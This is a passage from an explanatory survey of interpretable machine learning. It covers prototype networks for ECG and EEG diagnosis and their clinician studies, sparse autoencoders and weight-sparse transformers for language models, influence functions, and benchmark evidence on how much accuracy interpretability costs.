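$$q_{kl} = \frac{\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v^{+} + v^{-})}}$$

where *ā*⁺ is the prototype's average similarity to recordings with the diagnosis, *ā*⁻ is the average for the others, and *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ are the variances in the two groups. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.3 and both standard deviations are 0.15, then *q* is 2. An algorithm gives every diagnosis 14 prototypes, uses each prototype at most once, and makes the sum of the *q* values as large as possible. Projection then replaces each prototype with a one-second stretch of a real ECG from a patient with that diagnosis, and a logistic model makes the predictions from the similarities.

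The assignment must give every diagnosis prototypes, even when none of them fits. PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs, has 71 labels. At 14 prototypes per label, they take up 994 of the 1,000 prototypes, so the algorithm can discard only six. Third-degree heart block occurs in 12 of the 17,418 training recordings, and all 14 of its prototypes have to come from those 12. Projection guarantees that a displayed heartbeat belongs to a patient with the diagnosis, but not that it is a typical example.

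One second is enough to show the shape of a heartbeat but may be too short for a rhythm that develops over several beats. ProtoECGNet, an earlier network by Sethi and colleagues, has three branches for different kinds of diagnosis, and Song and colleagues suggest extending ProtoSSL in the same way. ProtoECGNet also allows for patients with several heart conditions at once, whereas ProtoPNet assumes that every image belongs to a single class. ProtoECGNet's training keeps the prototypes of diagnoses that often occur together close in latent space.

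Seven final-year medical students judged explanations from ProtoSSL and from a network that had learned its prototypes directly from the diagnoses. They saw 20 PTB-XL cases, five for each of four conditions, with the matched one-second segment highlighted in the full ECG. For each case, they judged whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis, and then whether it convincingly matched the patient's ECG. They also said which model's example was better.

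| What the students judged | Accepted, ProtoSSL | Accepted, supervised network | Preferred ProtoSSL | Preferred supervised network | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype alone | 91.4% | 66.4% | 45.7% | 17.9% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Prototype beside the patient's ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 4.3% |

The p-value was 0.0156 for both tasks, the lowest possible on this test with only seven students, so every student must have accepted more of ProtoSSL's examples. The students agreed much less about individual examples.

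The supervised network was nevertheless more accurate on PTB-XL, with an AUC of 0.900 against 0.881 for ProtoSSL. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses favours examples that separate the classes, which may not be the clearest examples of a disease. In one heart attack case, both prototypes showed the characteristic raised section of the curve, but it was more obvious in ProtoSSL's. Further training on the diagnoses raised ProtoSSL's AUC to 0.911, but the students did not judge that version, and its prototypes may have become less typical again.

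Learning without diagnoses helps most when labels are scarce. With 4,096 labelled ECGs for detecting structural heart disease, ProtoSSL reached an AUC of 0.765 with its prototypes unchanged and 0.782 after further training, compared with 0.738 for the supervised network.

The students saw only correct predictions, and the cases excluded other findings that could complicate the interpretation. The study therefore measured how good the students judged the explanations to be, not whether they could detect errors. Typical examples helped people reject wrong readings of Kannada digits, so ProtoSSL's examples might also help with ECGs, but they could also make a wrong diagnosis look more convincing.

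### EEG readers with a prototype beside the prediction

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of prototypes with clinicians. Its network sorts EEG recordings from intensive care into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". It compares each whole 50-second recording with prototypes, which are real recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. Some prototypes belong to two classes because many recordings fall between a seizure and a milder pattern.

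Each prototype's contribution to a class is its similarity to the new recording multiplied by its affinity, the strength of its connection to that class. On one screen, the three main prototypes had similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760 and affinities of 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548. Their contributions were 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417. The least similar of the three contributed most, so a reader can't rank their contributions by similarity alone.

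Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without, in random order. The group included doctors, a nurse and an EEG technician, but no EEG specialists. On average, they classified 47 per cent correctly on their own and 71 per cent with help, and all eight improved.

This is a large gain, but the prototypes may not have caused it. The display combined one prototype with a bar chart of the network's predicted probabilities, and no group saw the bar chart alone. A participant could have ignored the prototype and chosen the pattern with the highest bar. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) also report in their preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, that agreement between pairs of participants rose from 47 to 62 per cent. Agreement could have risen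 because the prototypes gave everyone the same idea of where one pattern ends and another begins, or because everyone copied the same suggestions.

The average accuracy doesn't show whether participants rejected the network's mistakes either. The researchers chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and the network may make fewer mistakes on these than on ordinary recordings. At a second hospital, where far more recordings were in the "other" category, the network's average AUC was 0.85 instead of 0.91.

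Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the display doesn't explain the similarity. A clinician has to work out how much the height of the waves or the distance between peaks affects it. A specialist may be able to do this by comparing several matches, but the study's participants were not specialists and saw only one prototype at a time.

### How often doctors would see a prototype

Many medical networks that use prototypes don't present them as explanations. *Deep Prototype Learning*, which covers research up to November 2026, found 486 studies on medical imaging and examined 101 in detail. Only 26 of the 101 give an explicit part-based or case-based explanation, and only four of those test whether the explanation is faithful. In the rest, the prototypes are implicit and may, for example, serve as the average of a class or help a network learn from very few labelled scans.

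A part-based explanation matches a region of the image, as IAIA-BL does with a stretch of margin. A case-based explanation, in the survey's narrower sense, compares whole cases, as the EEG network does with recordings. Part-based explanations suit diseases that are visible in one place, and they show the doctor where to look. Some findings depend on the whole image or recording, such as whether a brain pattern affects one side or both, and a small part could leave out what matters.

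The figure of 26 in 101 doesn't estimate how common such explanations are in practice, because the survey selected the 101 studies mainly for new designs. Only 22 of the 101 are about classification, compared with 234 of all 486. Researchers show prototypes to users mostly in classification studies, so the share among all 486 may well be higher. The survey also excludes ECGs, EEGs and plain searches for similar cases.

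### Letting doctors question the similarity

A plain search finds similar past images without using them to make a prediction. As with patient records, which images count as similar depends on the doctor's question. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave pathologists tools to refine such a search by selecting a region of the tissue, picking out a good example among the results, or asking for more or less of a medical concept.

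The pathologists found the refined results more useful for diagnosis and preferred the tools to an ordinary search, though their diagnoses were about as accurate with either. They also used the tools in a way the designers hadn't planned, changing the search to find out what the algorithm was responding to and whether a surprising result was its mistake or their own. A fixed display of prototypes doesn't allow this. The pathologists also trusted the algorithm more when they used the tools, which is desirable only if the algorithm is reliable.

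In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), fourteen physicians saw the nearest neighbours of a heartbeat and could edit its shape to see how the prediction changed. They were better at connecting the model's uncertainty with medically relevant causes than when they used a display of feature importance. Because they had both tools, the study can't show how much the neighbours contributed. But editing addresses the weakness of showing neighbours alone, since a physician who suspects that the model is responding to the height of a wave can change the height and see whether the prediction changes.

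## Do these constraints carry over to text and language models?

Both constraints carry over to text, but neither has made a large language model interpretable by design. Researchers mostly use sparsity to describe large models after training, and have built sparse connections only into small ones. Prototype networks can classify short texts by comparing them with training examples. Finding the training examples that led a model to generate a particular sentence is much harder.

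Text lies between tables and images. A word means something on its own, so people can understand a list of the words that affected a prediction. But unlike a column in a table, a word can change meaning from one example to the next. "Charge" may be a fee, an accusation or the state of a battery, and "not" matters only through the words around it. Limiting a model to a few words, as LassoNet limits columns, would discard much of what a sentence means.

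A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its internal layers process the context, but many of their units respond to several unrelated things, as in image networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in latent space. A unit then contributes to many directions, so it is hard to tell from its value alone which concept is present.

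### A dictionary for a model's internal vectors

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from a model that has finished training. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, for example, a layer holds a vector **h** of 2,304 numbers at each token. Korznikov and colleagues rewrite this vector using a dictionary of 73,728 directions, of which only 80 to 320 are active at a time. The autoencoder calculates

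$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

Here **z** holds the activation of every dictionary entry, σ sets negative values to zero, and the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the entries' directions. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of **h**, and the second is the L1 penalty again, applied to learned features. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

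The loss is lower for shorter descriptions, which may not be the right ones. Suppose the vector (2, 1) combines a direction for "French", (1, 0), with one for "legal", (0, 1). A dictionary with both entries reconstructs it exactly, with activations of 2 and 1 and an L1 norm of 3. A single unit-length entry for "French legal text", pointing along (2, 1), also reconstructs it exactly, but with an activation of 2.24, so the loss for this vector is lower with the combined entry.

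A sparse autoencoder normally describes the model without constraining it. The language model still computes its predictions from the dense vector **h**, so the features are a post-hoc explanation that omits whatever the reconstruction misses. In an image network with a sparse final layer, by contrast, the prediction itself depends on the few features shown.

### Training with most connections at zero

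Weight sparsity can constrain a transformer during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained on Python code. After every training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Each unit can exchange information with only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

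The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm removed as many units as it could while keeping the loss at a fixed target. It removed a unit by freezing it at its average value, so the unit could no longer carry information about the input. The remaining units and connections form a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model depended on it.

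The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can follow the whole calculation, which is rare for any part of a language model.

Another circuit determines how many brackets the model uses to close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. But this prediction came from researchers who had spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked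 simple.

Making the weights sparser lowers capability, while making the model larger with the same number of non-zero weights raises capability and makes circuits smaller. Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones, because they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights as a challenge. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translation between their internal vectors. The sparse model is then a description of the dense one, and the translation may be inaccurate.

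Small circuits can still consist of connections that nobody can explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25 per cent.

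Short rules reliably described when a weight matters for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. The rules were tested on text that was not used to write them. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short, reliable rule. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes, and the test involved no human readers.

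Designers can also limit the number of active units instead of the number of non-zero weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built this way, whose units scored 0.866 on an automated test of interpretability. The significance of that score depends on how the test works.

### Automated scores and tests with people

People can't check tens of thousands of dictionary entries, so researchers usually use language models instead. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. Another uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The description's score is the accuracy of these predictions or their correlation with the real activations.

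Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a high score shows that training has found meaningful features. They trained autoencoders with some parts kept at or near random values. These scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. But the features were not wholly random. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so the learned component could still be up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. The result is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong.

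The test items can also reveal the answers. In a common test called fuzzing, the judge is given a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit a feature's description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests of GPT-2 features and found an average of 3.6 marks in passages where the feature was inactive, against 1.9 where it was active. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions.

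The language models don't seem to have exploited this shortcut, since removing it left the score of the one tested unchanged. The descriptions were also informative. On passages built without such clues, a judge's predicted activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331 when it read the right description and at 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled. Chen concludes that the level of a score reveals little about an explanation, but has not shown that published rankings of features are wrong.

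Tests with people are few and small. In one, from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), people saw five passages, four of which activated a feature, and picked the odd one out without a description of the feature. Across 56 features from a small language model, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features but below 30 per cent on one in seven. The judges were the researchers, who know what such features tend to look like, so other people might do worse.

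The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored the same features, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. *C²R* (2026) reports a similar check in which three annotators judged 30 features. Their answers matched a language model's 97.3 per cent of the time, although the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. These results give some support to using language models to judge when a feature is active. They don't show that knowing when a feature is active helps anyone predict the output of the model being explained or notice its mistakes.

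### Would another training run find the same features?

If a sparse autoencoder's dictionary lists the concepts a model really uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained identically except for their random starting values, and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared.

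In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features in GPT-2 were more reproducible than those in the earlier study. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each, and counted a feature as found again if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The model and dictionary were smaller than in the earlier study, which may account for some of the difference.

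Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones often responded to fragments of spelling, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Together, they covered much the same region of latent space in every run. Two runs can cover the same space without sharing any features. For example, an even mixture of four perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.5 with each of them, too low to count as a match, but four such mixtures can cover the same space as the original directions.

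Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features more reproducible but barely changes the usual scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder and decoder directions closely matched those of a single feature in the larger run.

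| Training tokens | Features shared, TopK-type autoencoder | Features shared, L1 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, and the automated interpretability score did not rise consistently with more data. Someone who checked only those measures could accept the small run and base an argument on a feature that a larger run would not contain. In one weakly matched pair, the small run's feature responded to the word "average", while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting.

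*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025) helps explain the disagreement. Tang, Saini and colleagues prove that even if a model's vectors are sparse sums of true features, an autoencoder can have zero reconstruction error (in a close approximation of the loss) without recovering any of those features.

Training can also stop at a bad solution. Suppose there are two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one dictionary entry responds equally to both and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while a second entry never responds. The squared error is ½ for each feature, and no small change to the weights reduces it, so gradient descent stays there. The first entry then has two meanings and the second is dead, and both faults are common in practice. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some entries to directions known to be meaningful. This improved recovery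 of the true features in their tests, but it requires knowing some of the features beforehand.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data in which the true features were known and some occurred much more often than others. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, though they explained 71 per cent of the variation in the vectors. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were nearly all frequent ones, which is worrying if the concept of interest is rare, such as an intention to deceive.

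### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Imperfect features could still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They compared two kinds of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. One kind used the whole vector, and the other used only a few autoencoder features. They hoped the sparse probes would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and cope better with new kinds of requests.

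The dense probe generalized better than the sparse ones. It was almost perfect, even on requests disguised in ways that were not in its training data. A probe with a single feature could not even fit the training data, and one with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original vector. This is direct evidence that the reconstruction is not fully faithful to the original, and it suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

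The features did help the researchers find another kind of error. The harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as closing brackets, and the researchers corrected this before the comparison. They think simpler methods might have found the problem too. They later gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, because there a feature only has to give researchers something to check.

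### Prototypes for short texts

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) applies the idea of ProtoPNet to text. A language model turns each token into a vector, an attention layer gives each token a weight, and the weighted sum of the token vectors represents the whole text. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the text's similarities to about a thousand prototypes, as in ProtoPNet. The prototypes therefore constrain the classification, but the language model that produces the vectors remains as opaque as before.

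Proto-lm trains with cluster and separation terms similar to ProtoPNet's, but its cluster term averages the squared distances to the *K* farthest prototypes of the correct class, while ProtoPNet's uses only the distance to the closest one. If the squared distances are 1, 4 and 9 and *K* is 2, ProtoPNet's term is 1 and Proto-lm's is 6.5. A large *K* draws many prototypes to the same training texts, so users see more repetition.

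Proto-lm shows users a prototype by displaying the training text of the same class whose vector is nearest to it. In the formula for this step, the prototype keeps its own vector, whereas ProtoPNet's projection would move it to the text's vector. The displayed text may therefore differ somewhat from the prototype that the network compares with inputs.

Xie and colleagues tested simulatability by asking Mechanical Turk workers to guess a model's output after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either the five most similar prototypes or one of several post-hoc explanations that mark important words. Three workers judged 50 examples from each of two tasks. One task was to decide whether a film review is positive, and the other was to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

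| Explanation | Model's output guessed, reviews | Model's output guessed, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Most similar prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The lead over LIME is only about four answers out of 150 for reviews and two or three out of 150 for questions. The comparison with random prototypes is not very informative either, because they led people to score slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best model classified about 97 per cent of reviews correctly, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged every review correctly would have matched the model's output more often than the participants did. In another condition, workers also saw the model's output, and their accuracy fell slightly because they copied its mistakes.

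*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models in place of people to predict a text classifier's outputs, with or without a list of the concepts the classifier used. When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", the explanations made no detectable difference, presumably because the language models could solve the task themselves. When the names were replaced by labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Hiding the class names separates understanding the model from understanding the text, so it would also make a study of Proto-lm more convincing. The ranking of explanation types was similar across three language models, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof it would be similar for people.

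### When the past case is one of billions of documents

Proto-lm chooses between a few classes using about a thousand stored cases. A chatbot writes one token at a time, and its cases are its training documents, which may number in the billions. It does not look them up as it writes, because their effect is already in the weights. A training document shown beside an answer is therefore a post-hoc explanation. Some systems do search for documents and add them to the prompt. Users can then see which documents the model received, but not how much it relied on them.

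One way to find relevant training documents is to search for passages that repeat or resemble the answer. This shows that the model could have learned the answer there, but not that it did. Influence functions, a method from statistics, instead estimate how much the loss on an answer *q* would change if training had left out a document *z*:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

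Here *N* is the number of documents, ∇*L* shows how the loss changes with each weight, and *H* contains the second derivatives of the average loss. The formula resembles the one that splits a small network's decision into contributions from past cases, but for a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, which is rarely true of a large model.

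Even an exact calculation of each document's influence could mislead. If ten thousand pages give the boiling point of water, deleting any one of them hardly changes the model's answer, so each page's influence is close to zero even though the model learned the fact from them together. A display of the top three documents would also omit many small contributions. In the electricity example, such contributions together outweighed the displayed cases. Nobody can inspect the whole collection the way a radiologist can inspect 11 prototypes, because reading a billion documents at one per second would take almost 32 years.

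Retraining the model without the documents would test the explanation, but this takes far too much computation to do for each answer. Supporting documents can also make a wrong answer look right, as similar examples did with birds and dog breeds. If a model repeats a popular myth, the documents that most supported its answer probably state it too, and a reader may take them as confirmation.

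## How much accuracy do these constraints cost?

The loss of accuracy depends on the data and on how tight the constraint is. On tabular data, readable additive models compare well with many older methods, but the best neural networks of 2026 predict better. On bird photographs, a constrained network can come within one or two percentage points of an ordinary network's accuracy, although research groups report very different accuracies for the same design.

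### No general trade-off, but a price for very small models

In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues write that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But they concede that making a model sparser almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, particularly when the model is extremely small.

These statements are compatible because a model doesn't have to be tiny to be interpretable. Suppose a forest of 500 decision trees and an additive model with 20 curves both classify 80 per cent of patients correctly, while a single yes-or-no question classifies 70 per cent correctly. Accuracy stays the same if the additive model replaces the forest, but falls by ten percentage points if the model is then cut down to one question.

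However, the claim is hard to refute if designers can keep enlarging a model until it is accurate enough and still call it interpretable. Rudin (2025) sets a limit in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counting a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The six-item seizure score is simple by this standard, but the hospital readmission model, with 4,456 terms, is not.

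Poor training methods can also make simple models look worse than they are. CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, does not revise earlier splits, even bad ones. On a small standard data set, it produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69 per cent test accuracy, while a modern method that searches for the best tree produced one with 9 leaves and 73 per cent test accuracy.

### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

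The theoretical case against a trade-off starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set for models of any kind, not only for subsets of features, as

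$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

where 𝓕 is the family of models under consideration, *L̂* is the average loss on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model's loss is 0.20 and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with a loss of at most 0.21.

If the set of good models is large, it is likely to include some simple ones. Suppose 1 per cent of all the models in a family are good, and the simple models are a random sample of 500 from that family. The chance that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. If only one model in ten thousand is good, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

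In practice, simple models are not a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, and they could all be bad in the same way. A more realistic version of the argument therefore assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that models close together have similar losses. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and every model near it, it must also contain a simple one. But a guarantee about new cases requires a simple model among those that predict well on unseen data, and nobody can check that in advance. As a practical check, Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different methods and treating similar results as a sign that the Rashomon set is large.

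*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods for predicting loan defaults, using credit records from the scoring company FICO. Their accuracies ranged from 69.7 to 73.8 per cent. The most accurate was a readable model that combines several small scores. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2 per cent, and a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72 per cent. The models also relied on different inputs. Scrambling one risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees (many small trees that correct one another's errors) by 18 per cent, but that of the readable model by only 1 per cent.

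Noise helps explain such ties. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as illness or losing a job, that no credit record contains. A complex model can fit the effects of these chance events in the training data and then predict worse on new applicants, so its designer has to simplify it.

The argument is much weaker when the input determines the answer through a complicated rule. Very few models may then be accurate, and none of them has to be simple. Rudin puts photographs and language in this category, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Low-noise problems can still have simple solutions. Almost every method does well on handwritten digits, for example, because the ten classes are far apart. For photographs in general, the argument doesn't establish whether a simple and accurate model exists, and only experiments can show how much the constraints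 reduce accuracy.

The Rashomon set also depends on which models the researchers considered. If five methods tie, a sixth may still beat them all, and this has since happened with tabular data.

### Neural networks have caught up on tables

Results on the main public benchmarks no longer support the 2021 statement by Rudin and colleagues that neural networks "generally find no advantage" on tabular data. In the first results from *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets, two conventional neural networks were already slightly ahead of the best boosted trees, and linear models were near the bottom.

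Tabular foundation models have since moved much further ahead. A developer trains such a network once, usually on a huge number of artificial tables. An analyst then gives it a new table's labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it answers without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that these models predict by a fairly simple comparison with the labelled rows. They therefore loosely resemble the nearest-neighbour method, but many layers of calculation determine what counts as similar, so a user can't follow the comparison.

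The following results are from Cheng and colleagues' copy of the TabArena rankings in autumn 2026. A method with an Elo rating 400 points above another's should beat it on about 91 per cent of data sets. The last two columns give the average percentage by which the best method for each data set reduces the listed method's error. Classification means predicting a category, and regression means predicting a number.

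| Method | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Possible error reduction, classification | Possible error reduction, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,845 | 2,144 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| RealMLP (conventional network) | 1,464 | 1,670 | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
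| Additive model with pairs | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model, 2025) | 1,279 | 1,195 | 23.5% | 13.3% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The additive model is the type Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Kumo-Tabular's Elo lead over it implies a win on about 97 per cent of classification data sets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so the error columns better show how much accuracy is lost. If the additive model has an AUC of 0.85, its error is 0.15, and reducing that by 22 per cent raises the AUC to about 0.88. This overstates what a user would gain, because nobody knows beforehand which method will be best on a given table. The difference is still real, and for regression with a plain linear model the loss of accuracy is very large.

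The gap between additive and foundation models is also recent. Over all 51 data sets, the 2025 version of TabPFN scored 1,246 and the additive model scored 1,254. That version of TabPFN was designed for at most 10,000 rows, and 22 of the data sets have more, which may have hurt its performance. By November 2026, the foundation models LimiX-2-1016 and Kumo-Tabular led the ranking, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

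*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, finds that carefully tuned conventional networks, not foundation models, are still best on very large tables and when the test data come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. Both kinds of model are neural networks, so these results also count against the 2021 statement.

The gains may extend to noisy problems such as predicting loan default, where Rudin, Zhong and colleagues expected complex models to have no advantage. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3, the predecessor of TabPFN-3.5, had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. However, CatBoost isn't a readable model, so this comparison doesn't measure the accuracy lost by using one, and the number of wins doesn't show how large the gains were.

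Simplicity helps protect a model against fitting chance patterns, but so does training on many artificial tables, which teaches the model which patterns are plausible. This may be why a network can outperform simpler models even on noisy data. If so, noise makes simple models competitive with networks trained on one table alone, but not necessarily with networks that have also learned from other tables.

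Studies that defend interpretable models often address a narrower question than how much accuracy interpretability sacrifices. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. It cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and co-workers as strong evidence against a trade-off, but it includes no black-box models, so it can't measure one itself. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones, but whether the difference matters depends on the decision being made.

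### Bird photographs

Rudin and colleagues counted ProtoPNet among the image networks that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. Schlinge and colleagues disagreed in 2025, calling it a still unsolved problem to match the accuracy of black-box networks. The standard test uses the collection of images of 200 bird species, but models can be compared fairly only if they share the same underlying image network, and even then the published figures vary widely.

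The table includes Lin and Wright's DAPL design, which gives each of a species' ten prototypes its own attention head. An attention head is a part of the network that learns to detect a particular kind of pattern.

| Image network | Design | Trained by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary network | Norrenbrock and colleagues | 86.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CHiQPM, five features per species | Norrenbrock and colleagues | 85.3% |
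| ResNet-50 | ProtoPNet, cosine similarity | Moffett and colleagues | 86.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoPNet, squared distance | Moffett and colleagues | 84.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoPNet, squared distance | Schlinge and colleagues | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50 | PIP-Net | Schlinge and colleagues | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ProtoPool | Schlinge and colleagues | 67.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | ProtoPNet, squared distance | Moffett and colleagues | 69.2% |
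| DenseNet-161 | ProtoPNet, squared distance | Lin and Wright | 76.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | DAPL | Lin and Wright | 81.7% |

The first two rows are the only direct comparison with an ordinary network, and there, using five features per species lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. For part-prototype networks, the apparent loss depends on whose figures one uses. ProtoPNet is 0.1 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 in its best version and 16.4 points less accurate in its worst. Neither Schlinge and colleagues nor Lin and Wright include an ordinary network in their main results, so readers can use their figures to rank the constrained designs but not to measure how much the constraint lowers accuracy.

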